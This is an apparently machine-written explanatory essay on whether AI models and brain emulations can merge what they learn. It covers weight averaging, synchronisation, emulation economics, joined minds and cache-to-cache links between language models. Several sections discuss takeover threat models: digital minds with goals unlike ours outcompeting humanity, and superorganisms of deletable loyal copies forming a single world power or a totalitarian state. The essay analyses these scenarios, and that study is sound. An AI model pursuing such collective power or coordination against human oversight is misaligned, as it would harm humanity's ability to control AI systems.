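# How the Claim That AI Minds Can Merge Entered AI Risk Arguments

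## What it means to say that digital minds can merge

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. The term covers both artificial intelligences and emulations, which are hypothetical software copies of particular human brains and which much of the literature calls uploads or ems. Since the 1980s, writers on the future of AI have argued that digital minds could pool what they learn in ways humans cannot. On this view, two digital minds could transfer their experience to each other, whereas two people who have spent ten years in different professions can only talk, write things down and teach.

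The claim bears on AI risk because it affects how quickly a population of AIs could catch up with humanity. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Kaj Sotala (2012) says the central danger is digital minds whose goals differ greatly from ours and which, as a group, are better at achieving their goals than we are at achieving ours. Sotala lists the transfer of skills between minds as one of their advantages. If it works well, every copy can soon have a skill that one copy learns. Otherwise, a million copies are still a large workforce, but they have to teach each other.

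Writers have used "merging" and "sharing" to describe several different operations, and success at one is weak evidence that the others will work. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a neural network stores what it learns.

### Weights, training and fine-tuning

An artificial neural network is a long calculation. Numbers representing the input, such as the words of a question, pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own adjustable numbers, called weights, then adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. Differences in weights explain why one network can draft a contract while another of the same design produces gibberish. Even a small language model has billions of weights.

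Training sets the weights, which begin as random numbers. A program runs the network on an example and scores the error as a single number, the loss. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would reduce the loss, and nudges each one accordingly. With *w* for the whole list of weights and *L(w)* for the loss, one step of training is

*w* ← *w* − η∇*L(w)*

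where ∇*L(w)*, the gradient, gives the direction and steepness for each weight, and η is a small step size. Fine-tuning is the same procedure on narrower material. It starts from the weights of an already trained network, the base model, and usually moves them much less than the original training did.

As a rule, no stretch of the resulting file holds contract law and nothing else. Fine-tuning on contracts shifts a great many weights slightly, and those same weights also take part in grammar, arithmetic and whatever else the network can do. (An assistant can also work from a document that someone puts in front of it. That leaves the weights alone, and when the document goes, so does the knowledge.)

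Copying the whole file, by contrast, requires no understanding of how the model works. The weights are a list of numbers that any computer can duplicate exactly, and the copy will behave as the original does. The economist Robin Hanson (1994) relies on the same point for emulations in *If Uploads Come First*, where he argues that a programmer can move software to a new machine without knowing how it works, as long as they know the language it is written in.

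Brains have no such file. A human brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, and much of what it has learned is stored in the connections between them. No instrument can read out all of those connections or write them into another brain. Each brain also grows its own wiring, so a connection in one person's brain has no counterpart at the same location in another's. Each person therefore has to learn from scratch, and Sotala estimates that it takes close to two or even three decades before a child can do productive work. Emulations avoid this problem only if someone invents a scanner that can read out the connections.

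### Two assistants, four operations

A developer could make two copies of a base model that works as a general assistant, then fine-tune one on law and the other on medicine. If *w*₀ is the base model's list of weights, the law assistant has weights *w*₀ + τ(law) and the medical assistant has *w*₀ + τ(medicine), where each τ is the change in weights from the extra training, which researchers also call a task vector. Because both assistants started as the same model, each weight in one corresponds to the weight at the same position in the other. For example, the five-millionth weight might be 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the law assistant and 0.48 in the medical one. Much of the modern debate about merging is about what anyone can usefully do with billions of such pairs of numbers at once.

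The simplest operation is to copy a whole mind. A hospital that copies its medical assistant a thousand times has a thousand medical assistants, none of which knows any more law than the original did. Copying spreads what one mind knows but doesn't combine it with what another mind knows, and whatever a copy learns afterward stays with that copy. Hanson's economics of emulations requires only copying. So does *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Carl Shulman, 2010), in which copies of saved emulations do short jobs and are then deleted.

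Sharing transfers knowledge or skills between minds that stay separate. The law assistant might write a guide to malpractice for the medical assistant to read, as people already do for each other. Or it might send something people have no equivalent of, such as a file that installs the skill directly. Either way, there are still two assistants afterwards, one that knows law and one that knows medicine plus whatever law it received. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a variant in which even less is transferred, where uploads stop learning arithmetic and buy it from a specialist module whenever they need it. Similarly, the medical assistant would put its legal questions to the law assistant and never get better at law itself.

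In synchronisation, the copies keep working in different places, but at intervals a program combines their weight changes and loads the result into all of them. The two assistants end up identical, each with some knowledge of both law and medicine, and go back to work until the next round. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2023) describes this process in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, where a central server averages the updates from copies of a model and sends the result back to every copy.

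Suppose the two assistants synchronise after every training step. They start with exactly the same weights, and one computes its gradient on a legal case while the other computes its gradient on a medical case. The average of the two gradients equals the gradient of the average loss, so applying it to both copies has the same effect as one step by a single assistant that studied the two cases together. Hardly anything has merged, because there was only one learner from the start, running in two places.

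If the copies run for an hour or a month between rounds, the equality fails, because the law assistant takes its hundredth step from weights that the medical assistant does not have. As the time between rounds grows, synchronisation at some point becomes merging proper, which means combining minds that have already diverged. After the law assistant has spent a year in a firm and the medical assistant a year in a hospital, someone might want one assistant that knows what both know. For the weight in the example, averaging the two files gives 0.505, while adding both changes to the base model gives 0.51. Fine-tuning produced neither value, and no theorem guarantees that either will work. The merged assistant might match both specialists, know each field a little less well, or be useless at both.

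Some ways of attempting a merger don't involve arithmetic on weights. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes connecting minds until each can use what the other knows, a process it calls coalescence. Another method is distillation, in which a single new model learns to imitate the outputs of both specialists. Whatever the method, the test is to give the merged assistant the law and medical exams, compare its marks with those of the two specialists, and then set it a problem that needs both fields, such as a drug interaction that shifts legal liability from the doctor to the manufacturer. Such problems are a large part of the reason to merge the assistants, because if they only shared information, one would first have to realise that the other needed to hear about the interaction.

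The literature tends to conflate these operations, sometimes within a paragraph. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) has an entry on "memory sharing" in its list of the advantages of digital minds, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. The entry moves directly from minds that swap data files to a billion copies that synchronise their databases every hour or so. Sotala's two 2012 papers, published in the same journal, classify the transfer of skills differently. The paper with Valpola treats copying memories as a special case of coalescence, while the solo paper treats copying part of a mind as a special case of copying all of it.

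The second classification makes the transfer look easier than it is. Copying a whole mind is easy because nobody has to know what any part of it does. Copying only the law assistant's legal knowledge requires finding that knowledge first, and then fitting it into a network whose other weights have changed. Sotala does add a condition, that minds could trade skills "to the extent that skills can be modularized", but meeting that condition is nearly all of the difficulty.

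The claim discussed here is that digital minds can merge what they have learned. It is separate from the claim that rival AIs might merge their goals by agreement, for instance by building a joint successor that pursues a compromise between them.

### The claim in print, 1986 to 2025

Sotala and Valpola observed that earlier work mostly treated uploads as things that could multiply but would then stay separate. That is a fair description of Hanson's and Shulman's work, though the idea of merging was by then more than 25 years old. The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986) that two copies of a person could separate, have different experiences and later combine their memories. He repeated the proposal in *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *Technological Singularity* (1993),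 counted the merging of minds among the essential features of a world with superhuman intelligence. Sotala had also argued for joined minds before the two papers of 2012, in a post to a futurist mailing list titled *Individualistic upload societies realistic?* (2009). The most recent text in the table, *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes a company with AIs in every post.

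| Year | Text | What passes between minds |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Moravec, *Dualism Through Reductionism* | Memories, skills, attitudes and personalities, between copies or between different people |
| 1988 | Moravec, *Mind Children*, as adapted in *After Life* (1989) | The same, with selective merging as a form of communication |
| 1993 | Vinge | "Pieces of ego", among minds with very fast links |
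| 1994 | Hanson | Nothing after the moment of copying; merging comes up only in an aside on how the upload era might end |
| 2004 | Bostrom | The services of specialist modules that many uploads connect to |
| 2009 | Sotala, mailing-list post | Knowledge, among joined uploads and most easily among copies |
| 2010 | Shulman | Nothing after the moment of copying; fresh copies replace used ones |
| 2012 | Sotala and Valpola | Whatever either mind can consciously access, through direct connections |
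| 2012 | Sotala, solo paper | Self-contained skill modules; also thoughts, between joined minds |
| 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, from AI Impacts | Data files, and databases that copies synchronise |
| 2023 | Hinton, on Steinhardt's credit | Weight updates, among copies of one model |
| 2023 | Steinhardt | Averaged weight updates, among as many as a million copies or more |
| 2025 | Patel | Summaries, internal representations and direct edits to weights, between a central model and its specialised copies |

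The table includes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, because Steinhardt thanks him for first making the argument about shared updates.

Descriptions of what passes between minds changed over these four decades. Moravec wrote of memories and skills as if they were separate items that a mind could pick up or put down. By 2023, the item was a weight update, which researchers can average and test on ordinary networks.

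The conditions attached to the claim also vary. In 1986 Moravec held that memories could merge "if mind programs are adequately understood". The matching sentence in the 1989 article omits this condition. In 2014 Bostrom introduced a different one. He argued that direct transfer needs a standard format for representing what a mind knows, so it would not work between just any two machine intelligences. He added that first-generation emulations of human brains, in particular, could not easily swap high-level thoughts, although Moravec had first proposed merging for uploaded human minds.

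## Emulation economics: copying minds without merging them

The early economic arguments about digital minds were about emulations and depended only on copying minds. Hanson's 1994 article assumes that researchers learn to simulate the parts of a brain, such as its cells and synapses, well before they understand how those parts produce a mind. They could then scan a skilled worker and run the simulation as another worker who is already trained, even though they still could not redesign a mind or write one from scratch.

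### Why copying continues until wages collapse

Hanson's example is an emulated contract lawyer who gets an offer from someone willing to pay for a copy. The original would keep the spouse, the job and the possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson supposes that the lawyer doesn't care whether more people like them exist. Such a lawyer might well agree if the copy's life would be worth living, that is, if its wages plus interest on any starting wealth would cover some minimum standard of living. The copy could even start in debt, having borrowed the price of its own brain and body, and still be glad to exist.

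In symbols, with *w* for the wage, *m* for the lowest income the lawyer would accept, *D* for the debt and *r* for the interest rate, the lawyer agrees to another copy as long as

*w* ≥ *m* + *rD*

Each copy is one more contract lawyer looking for work, which lowers *w*, and the copying stops when *w* reaches *m* + *rD*. Only a few lawyers need to be willing to copy themselves, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. The one with the lowest *m* goes on copying after the others have stopped, and its copies end up making up a large fraction of the profession. Many of the previous contract lawyers lose their jobs, even though there are now more contract lawyers overall.

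If no emulation has learned a trade yet, the same calculation applies with the cost of training added. If the wage is high enough, someone lends a copy the money to learn the trade and then sells copies of the trained worker. Hanson compares this to the software business, where a firm pays once to develop a product and charges more than the cost of an extra copy until it recovers that investment. Skills therefore spread through his economy without any transfer between minds. An employer who needs a lawyer and an engineer buys a copy of each and has no particular need for one mind that is both.

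Hanson expects emulations' wages to fall to near subsistence. He grants that few productive people today would accept so little, but he does not expect this to last, because a copy inherits its original's values much more reliably than a child inherits a parent's. People willing to work for less would leave more copies, and investors would speed this up by looking for capable candidates with extreme or pliable values. Over many rounds of copying, wages would approach the point where any further cut would reduce a worker's output so much that the output would not cover even the lower standard of living. For a mind that runs as software, most of that subsistence income would pay for hardware. If scanning is expensive or computers are very cheap by then, copies of the first few dozen people could hold nearly all the jobs.

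Some copies will fail to earn enough to pay for their hardware and will lose it. Hanson expects evolution to favour people who regard this as not much worse than forgetting a party because they were too drunk, since "they" lose only what has happened since the last copy was made. He discusses how people feel about this kind of death, but not the value of what the failed copy had learned.

Hanson mentions merging once, when he describes how this world might end. People might eventually learn enough about the high-level organisation of the brain to modify it substantially, "perhaps merging distinct copies or splitting off 'partials' of minds". At that point, he writes, the era of uploads would be over and many of his conclusions might no longer apply. So his uploads stay separate because the scenario begins before people understand minds well enough to combine them, and he doesn't argue that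 merging is impossible.

### Save, copy, delete

Shulman starts from the same market and argues that the winners would be superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, usually by accepting deletion. He describes several ways to make money from workers who are willing to be deleted.

People work much better at some times than at others because they get tired, bored and distracted, and they do no work while asleep. The owner of an emulation could save its state regularly and work out which save was the most productive. Whenever a short task came up, the owner would start a copy from that save, let it do the task, delete it and give the hardware to a fresh copy. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour or so. But deleting a copy also deletes everything it learned,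 except what it wrote down. If a client's contracts all use the same confusing definition, the ten-thousandth copy has to puzzle it out again.

Some jobs need more preparation than that. For those, one copy would study the material, and the owner would take a new snapshot of that copy and start the short-lived copies from it. This preserves what the copy learned before the snapshot, but not what the short-lived copies learn afterward. Splitting the material between two copies that study at the same time doesn't help either, because each snapshot would contain only half the knowledge.

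Shulman expects more from experiments in training, because improvements in training can build on each other, while the saved peak state gives a one-time boost to output. A superorganism could put thousands or millions of copies of one emulation through different courses, test them, base the next generation on the best performers and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most such alterations would leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, so the scheme works only if the experimenters can delete the failures and reuse the hardware.

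The experimenters still know which course worked best, and some of the methods they discover will also work on unrelated emulations. But they lose whatever the rejected trainees had learned. Selection keeps or discards whole minds, so if the trainee who came second overall was the best at tax law, that knowledge is lost and somebody has to teach it again to the winner.

If merging worked, it would remove this cost. Some invented numbers show how much that might be worth. A firm has 1,000 contracts to review for one client. A fresh copy of its emulated lawyer takes an hour to review each one, and hardware costs $1 an hour. A copy that keeps running from day to day has to sleep and rest, so the firm pays for 24 hours of hardware to get eight hours of work. Once a copy has reviewed 100 of this client's contracts, each further one takes half an hour. The firm always has as much hardware as it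 wants, and the last row of the table assumes that merging is free and loses nothing.

| Method | Cost | Time | Contracts the saved lawyer remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lawyer reviews everything | $1,650 | 69 days | 1,000 |
| A fresh copy reviews each contract and is then deleted | $1,000 | 1 hour | 0 |
| One lawyer reviews 100, then 900 copies of that lawyer do the rest | $750 | 12½ days | 100 |
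| 100 copies review one each and merge, then 900 copies of the merged lawyer do the rest | $550 | 1½ hours | 100 |

The snapshot in the third row recovers part of what deletion wastes. Merging saves another $200, but its larger advantage is speed, because a hundred copies can gain in an hour the experience that takes one lawyer twelve and a half days. Merging's advantage over snapshots grows when the copies learn different things. If ten copies each spend a year on a different branch of law, snapshots give the firm ten specialists. To get one lawyer who knows all ten branches, the firm would have to merge the ten copies or keep a single copy studying for ten years.

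### From loyal copies to a single world power

Deletion can also limit changes in the copies' values. Copies made from one save all start with the same motives and loyalties, which their owner can examine beforehand through psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. Because their values could change as their experiences differ, Shulman proposes deleting each copy after a limited time, before its values have changed much, and starting another from the same save. Losing the copies' experience is an advantage here. A superorganism that merged the experience back into the save might have to repeat its tests after every merger, at least if changes in goals come along with the knowledge.

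Few people today would volunteer for this, but Shulman argues that a few could be enough. People who agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological continuity is what matters in survival might see deletion as no worse than losing the memory of one night. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Other volunteers might care more about a cause than about themselves. A soldier who would die once for a country might do it a hundred million times if other copies carried on the soldier's life.

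Competition would then increase the numbers of those who had agreed. When wages barely cover hardware, even a modest advantage in productivity lets one lineage outbid another for computers, and emulations that insist on staying alive can no longer afford to run. A superorganism can also protect its investment in training without help from the courts. If it has bred a better engineer, the engineer's copies can limit their own numbers to keep the price of their work from collapsing.

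A government could forbid all this within its borders. But Shulman thinks an emulation economy might double every few weeks, so a country that allowed superorganisms could soon be far richer and stronger than one that didn't. He adds a military advantage. Suppose two powers both have weapons of mass destruction, and either could wipe out the other by striking first, at the price of retaliation that kills 90% of its own population. For a society of individuals who value their own lives, this would be a catastrophe. A superorganism could rebuild its numbers from saved copies with the hardware it captured, and its members might regard the loss as ordinary deletion. (Hanson's 1994 article had found no clear military implications in uploading beyond the speed of the transition and the general risks of change.)

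Inside a country, copies of one saved state could fill the army, the civil service and the police, with a fresh copy replacing each one after it had worked briefly. There might be one official for every other resident. Shulman says such a state could enforce a liberal constitution or ban dangerous weapons, but could equally become a permanent totalitarian regime.

Superorganisms that distrust each other could use the same method to police a treaty. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams. The teams would run inside a program whose code everyone could examine, and they would send only short, public messages. Resetting the inspectors to their saved states would stop them from using what they had seen to help plan an attack, unless the attack was punishment for breaking the treaty. If enough parties joined, the arrangement would produce what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single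 power able to control the whole world. Shulman concludes that superorganisms make a world ruler with bad values more likely and unrestrained competition between emulations less likely. He therefore suggests selecting and shaping the first emulations carefully.

These steps all work even if copies pass on what they have learned only in the ways people already do. For example, a police copy can file a report before it is deleted. Shulman (2010) presented the argument for intelligent software in general, not only emulations, in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a seminar in Oxford that January. If the argument is sound, digital minds could come to dominate the world without merging.

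### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, which separates a general claim about evolution from a narrower one about emulations. As he reconstructs it, the general claim is that shared values make coordination easier and require almost no resources, because a mind's values would fit in a small file that every part of a large system could use. Hanson doubts that values can be separated so neatly from the rest of a large mind. Parts that adapt to different local conditions may also develop different values, and finding and correcting the differences could take considerable resources. He points out that values are well integrated within a single brain, less so in a family or a firm, and even less in a nation. He adds that a system can coordinate poorly even when its parts agree perfectly on values.

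Hanson's objection to the narrower claim relies partly on the difficulty of merging. When copies adapt to different tasks, there may be "no easy way to merge their minds" into one with all their adaptations. A superorganism that allows only short-lived copies of one central emulation must therefore choose the version that does best on average, which may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson expects innovation to suffer greatly as a result. In his 1994 article he treated the lack of merging as a background condition, but here he uses it as an argument against superorganisms, so an easy and reliable way to merge copies would weaken his reply.

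The objection is strongest against a superorganism with only one saved mind, but Shulman's method doesn't require that limit. A group could keep a saved lawyer and a saved engineer, both trained from the same original, and start short-lived copies of each. It would have to test the loyalty of every specialist separately, since each could have changed during years of training. That seems a smaller handicap than making one generalist do everything, although neither Hanson nor Shulman estimates how much effort the testing would take. In a note added to the post, Hanson expects that all the workers in some range of tasks will be copies of one intensely trained emulation and will coordinate a bit better as a result. He sees no reason for this to extend to much larger scales.

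His remaining objections do not depend on merging. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could deliver most of the gains that Shulman attributes to loyalty. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Copies would need property rights anyway, to protect them from theft and enslavement by other people's copies, so extending those rights to dealings within a family would require little more. This is a good answer to the argument from productivity, but it is less convincing for wars and treaties, where Shulman saw some of a superorganism's main advantages, because there may be no court to enforce the contract.

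### Short-lived copies in *The Age of Em*

By 2016, Hanson had given short-lived copies of emulations a central place in the economy he described. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) calls these copies spurs. An emulation makes a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur stops running or retires by the end of it. Spurs do most of the work, and many of their tasks take about an hour as they experience it. In his chapter summary, Hanson writes that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three but "forego chances to learn from tasks". Emulations think of an ended spur as a part of their life they chose not to remember.

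Sometimes a spur is useful because its memories will be lost. A police spur can search through private records, report only the crimes it finds, and then end. Hanson also describes a "safe", a sealed computer that lets out a single bit of information. Two emulations who disagree each put a spur inside. One spur explains a secret to the other, and the bit shows whether the second spur was persuaded. If the spurs merged back into their originals, the secret would get out.

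On merging, Hanson keeps his 1994 assumption that brains are too poorly understood for anyone to usefully reorganise an emulation beyond a limited set of tweaks. "Mind merging" appears only in a late chapter, which lists it with quantum computing and smaller cities among possible variations on the main scenario. Almost all wages still fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, once a thousand humans have been scanned to compete for the jobs and a thousand useful tweaks exist. Employers train many copies, hoping they will differ widely, and then reproduce the best.

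The book also offers a partial substitute for merging, which is to run emulations faster. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, probably from a millionth to a million times human speed. An hour of experience therefore costs the same at any speed in that range. In the invented example, the lawyer who needed twelve and a half days to become familiar with a client's contracts could run a thousand times faster and be ready in eighteen minutes, for the same $300. Merging would still be $200 cheaper, but it would no longer save much time.

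Running an emulation faster doesn't help when it has to wait for the outside world, such as for a client's answer or for crops to grow. It also uses up the emulation's working life sooner. Hanson expects minds to become inflexible as they adapt to particular environments, so that within a few centuries of experience an emulation can no longer compete with younger ones and has to retire. One fast emulation therefore could not work a thousand careers in a row, but a thousand copies could each work one. On his account, merging those copies would not avoid the limit, because inflexibility comes from experience rather than age, and the merged mind would have a thousand careers' worth of experience.

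## Joining minds through direct connections

Hanson's and Shulman's emulations pass on what they learn by talking and writing, as people do. Other writers expected digital minds to connect directly, with signals travelling between them as they do between parts of one brain. Such a link might let one mind use what another is thinking at that moment. A much stronger claim is that it might also give the two minds a common memory. Experiments that link language models have since achieved a modest version of shared thinking, but they have not tested whether linked models can come to share a memory.

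### Cables, translation and bandwidth

Moravec's version of the idea begins with an operation that surgeons have sometimes used to treat epilepsy. They cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres through which the brain's two hemispheres mainly communicate. Patients seem to lose remarkably little. The damage shows up in careful tests, for example when a patient sees the written word "brush" and has to pick out the object by hand. The right hand finds it at once, but the left hand wanders, because the hemisphere that reads the word can no longer pass that information to the one that controls the left hand.

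In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec proposed cutting the corpus callosum and running a cable from both severed ends to a computer. At first the computer would only relay and observe the traffic between the hemispheres. Once it had learned to imitate them, it would add messages of its own and become part of the person's thinking. As the brain aged, the computer would take over its functions one by one.

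That scheme connects a brain to a machine. Well before 1986, Moravec had proposed connecting people with each other by merging their memories. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, his essay from the late 1970s, predicts that people will keep replacing their own skills with better ones from others, until individuality erodes and "an incredibly potent community mind" forms. Both that essay and Moravec's *After Life* end with our civilisation meeting an alien one and possibly fusing with it, which would require "only a translation scheme" between the two ways of representing memories. The word "only" greatly understates the difficulty, since the earlier essay concedes that translation may be quite difficult even for squid minds, which evolved independently of ours.

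The original symposium version of Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) suggests that a link carrying just 100 bits per second would help stroke patients. Surgeons might not need to choose the target neurons precisely, because people can learn to use whatever connections they get. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but only if engineers knew the fine structure of vision and placed a huge number of electrodes precisely. Adding a fast channel alongside the brain's existing ones would be much harder. Vinge therefore proposed placing the electrodes while the brain was forming, starting with animal embryos, so that the brain could grow around the link.

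The inventor Ray Kurzweil also forecast direct links to the brain. The publisher's summary of his *The Age of Spiritual Machines* lists information fed into our brains "along direct neural pathways". This too would send information from a machine to a person rather than join two minds.

### Why linked emulations might outcompete separate ones

In a February 2009 mailing-list post, *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, Sotala challenges Hanson's assumption that emulations stay separate individuals however many copies of them exist. The post draws on research into distributed cognition, which treats a group of people as one information-processing system. In an airliner's cockpit, for example, the other pilots hear flight control give the captain a new altitude and start adjusting before the conversation ends. If the captain can't make out the number, the co-pilot can supply it.

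On this view, a society is also a system for processing information, and the societies that do it fastest and most efficiently will outcompete the others. Brains do it well partly because their parts exchange information at high bandwidth. Emulations could connect whole minds in the same way, so Sotala expects that competition will push them to do it and that those that insist on staying separate will lose out. With enough bandwidth, the linked minds would give up some of their individuality and become hive minds, which might also absorb ordinary computer programs.

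Sotala expects this to take time, because each mind might need a custom-made link and closely linked systems can seriously damage each other, as computer viruses have shown. Both problems are smaller for copies of one person. A method that works for two copies will soon work for the rest, and copies can trust each other as much as they trust themselves.

The copies that are easiest to link have the least to tell each other. Two copies made this morning know almost all the same things. After ten years in different professions, they would have much more to exchange, but their brains would have changed in different ways, and their loyalties might have too. The cockpit is also a slightly awkward example, because it shows how well a group can coordinate with a few spoken words. The co-pilot can correct the captain because they heard the message separately. How much a direct link would add depends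 on how much time and information talking wastes, which Sotala does not estimate.

### A split brain in reverse

Three years later, Sotala and Valpola described three ways to build such links. The most direct is to connect two living brains roughly as the corpus callosum connects the two hemispheres. The callosum has 200 to 250 million fibres, and they think joining two minds would take a number of connections of the same order of magnitude, or at least millions. The devices of the time had far fewer. One array of 96 electrodes had let a person control a robotic hand by thought, and cochlear implants generally use 16 to 22 electrodes. Sotala and Valpola call the remaining work a matter of scaling up and improving existing techniques, but going from 96 connections to 200 million requires about two million times as many.

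Sotala and Valpola expect connecting two brains to produce a single mind because cutting the corpus callosum seems to split one mind into two. If the operation leaves two minds, each with its own knowledge, preferences and attention, then connecting two brains should produce one conscious process that can draw on the knowledge of both. Disconnecting them would produce two minds again, and neither could access what the other had stored. They would have to transfer anything they wanted to keep while they were still joined. Sotala and Valpola therefore regard the direct route as feasible in principle but not the best one.

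Psychologists have since questioned the premise. Jarrett (2017), in *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks*, points out that the original evidence for two minds in split-brain patients was mostly descriptive. If these patients still have one mind, something other than the callosum makes a mind single, and a cable modelled on the callosum might not turn two minds into one. Even if they do have two minds, the cable would connect two adult brains that had developed apart, whereas a person's hemispheres normally develop connected to each other.

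### Growing together through an exocortex

Sotala and Valpola prefer a second route, in which each person first gets an exocortex, an artificial extension that the brain learns to use as part of itself. People would then connect their exocortices to each other. One reason they prefer this route is that a biological brain apparently supports only one conscious train of thought at a time, because the activity of two would interfere. An exocortex could keep several trains of thought separate while giving them all the same memories.

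The proposal rests on three assumptions about the cerebral cortex. One is that the whole cortex runs variations of a single algorithm, so engineers would not have to copy hundreds of different ones. Sotala and Valpola cite an experiment on young ferrets (their paper calls them kittens) in which surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes to the area that normally handles hearing. That area then developed visual representations. Mice born with an extra gene for a light-sensitive pigment developed colour vision like that of primates. Adults can learn to see through a device that presses patterns onto the tongue.

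Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that neuroscientists disagree about how uniform the cortex is. They also note that it becomes less adaptable with age. Damage to the area responsible for colour vision can leave an adult permanently colour-blind, although a young child would probably recover. This is a difficulty for the proposal because its users would be adults, while the rewired ferrets were young. Sotala and Valpola suggest keeping enough of the exocortex adaptable, or continually adding fresh areas to it.

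They also assume that attention works through what neuroscientists call biased competition. Each area of the cortex interprets its own input, and when several interpretations are possible, signals from other areas determine which one prevails. The areas therefore tend to settle on the same object at the same time. An exocortex that followed this rule, and had enough connections to influence the other areas, would help determine which object they settled on and so take part in the person's attention.

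Finally, they assume that the cortex can already move information from place to place. Long-term memories form first in the hippocampus and gradually consolidate in the cortex. Some mammals sleep with one hemisphere at a time, and the sleeping hemisphere has no memory of what happened while it slept until both have been awake together. If a brain moves its memories in this way, it might gradually move them into an exocortex too.

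Even if all this is right, the new signals would be meaningless until each area learned from experience what they tend to accompany. Sotala and Valpola expect this to take at least days, and more likely months or years. To avoid repeating the process with every new partner, they suggest a standard interface, which they compare to a natural language. It would be slow to learn, but two strangers who knew it could connect at their first meeting and exchange tastes, images or abstract ideas much faster than in words.

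A standard interface would only carry signals. Sotala and Valpola propose creating a common memory by combining the changes that each train of thought makes to the synapses, the connections between neurons, and letting every train of thought use the resulting synaptic weights. This would make the memory last, but they give no method for combining the changes, and two trains of thought may well need to change the same synapse in opposite directions.

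Their third route is to turn both brains into emulations first. If one computer ran both Albert's brain and Bob's, adding a connection from one of Albert's neurons to one of Bob's might be no different from adding one within Albert's brain. They describe this as a more straightforward problem in computer science. Emulation removes the need for surgery, but someone would still have to decide which of the billions of neurons to connect, and Bob's brain would still have to learn what Albert's signals mean.

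Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that they gloss over most of the details. Human brains did not evolve to merge easily, and nobody knows what process would leave the joined mind sane. They also ask whether minds could separate after a long union without serious damage, and whether someone with a strong visual imagination could share it without losing some of it. Following Shulman, they suggest that emulations willing to be deleted could find the answers by trial and error. That would only be possible once the whole brain ran as software, which they expect to happen later than the exocortex.

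### Translating between separately trained networks

Artificial neural networks have the same translation problem, and researchers can measure it. Two networks that start from different random weights end up with different internal codes, even if they learn the same task from the same examples. A unit that responds to fur in one network may have no counterpart at the same position in the other.

Model stitching was an early way to study this, and researchers used it to compare image-recognition networks. They took the first layers of one trained network and the last layers of another, put a small new layer between them, and trained only that layer. If the stitched network classified images about as well as the originals, a simple translation was enough to make one network's signals usable by the other. This was often the case for networks of similar quality trained on the same images, which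 is encouraging for Moravec's translation scheme. But a stitched network only does a job that either original could do alone, so stitching is no evidence that two networks can add to each other's knowledge.

Experiments on language models come closer to that. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes two lists of numbers: a key, which helps determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which holds what the token contributes if it is relevant. The model stores these in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new word. Everything the model takes from the earlier text reaches its next word through this cache, so changing the cache has much the same effect as changing what the model has read.

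*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether a richer cache helps by itself. The researchers gave a model some worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the part of the cache that came from the examples. The model answered 58.4% of the questions correctly when it had never seen the examples, 63.4% when the examples stayed in the cache, and 62.3% when they were deleted. About four-fifths of the benefit remained after the deletion because reading the examples had changed how the model represented the question.

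They then compared the caches of two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, one with 4 billion weights and one with 0.6 billion. The caches were far apart, so the smaller model could not be expected to use the larger one's directly. A small trained network could convert the larger model's caches into the kind the smaller one uses, but the converted caches covered only part of the range of the smaller model's own. Fu and colleagues conclude that each model encodes text in its own way, and that even the larger model's encoding doesn't contain everything in the smaller one's.

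Their full system connects a model they call the Sharer to another they call the Receiver. Both read the same question. At each layer of the Receiver, a trained component called a fuser uses the two caches to compute an addition to the Receiver's cache:

*C*′ = *C* + *F*(*C*, *S*)

Here *C* is the Receiver's cache at that layer, *S* is the Sharer's cache at the matching layer, and *F* is the fuser. The method pairs the two models' last layers, then their second-to-last layers, and so on. Because the fuser adds to the Receiver's cache, the Receiver keeps its own representation of the question. The fuser also learns which layers to leave unchanged, since the first experiment had shown that enriching the wrong layers makes answers worse. Training uses 500,000 examples from a general collection and changes only the fuser's weights.

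On four sets of test questions, the linked models were on average 6.4 to 14.2% more accurate than single models. They were also about 3.1 to 5.4% more accurate than pairs in which the Sharer wrote an analysis of the question for the Receiver to read. Linking the models was on average about 2.5 times faster than having them exchange text. With one pair of small models, exchanging text took 1.6 seconds per question, including 1.3 seconds for the Sharer to write, while the linked pair took less than half a second.

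The speed gain comes from the Sharer no longer having to write anything. The accuracy gain is harder to interpret because the text arrangement was a weak baseline. The Sharer's message averaged 80 tokens, or a few sentences, and the Receiver could not ask questions about it. A longer conversation might have narrowed the accuracy gap, but it would also have taken more time. The models were also small by 2026 standards, with at most 14 billion weights.

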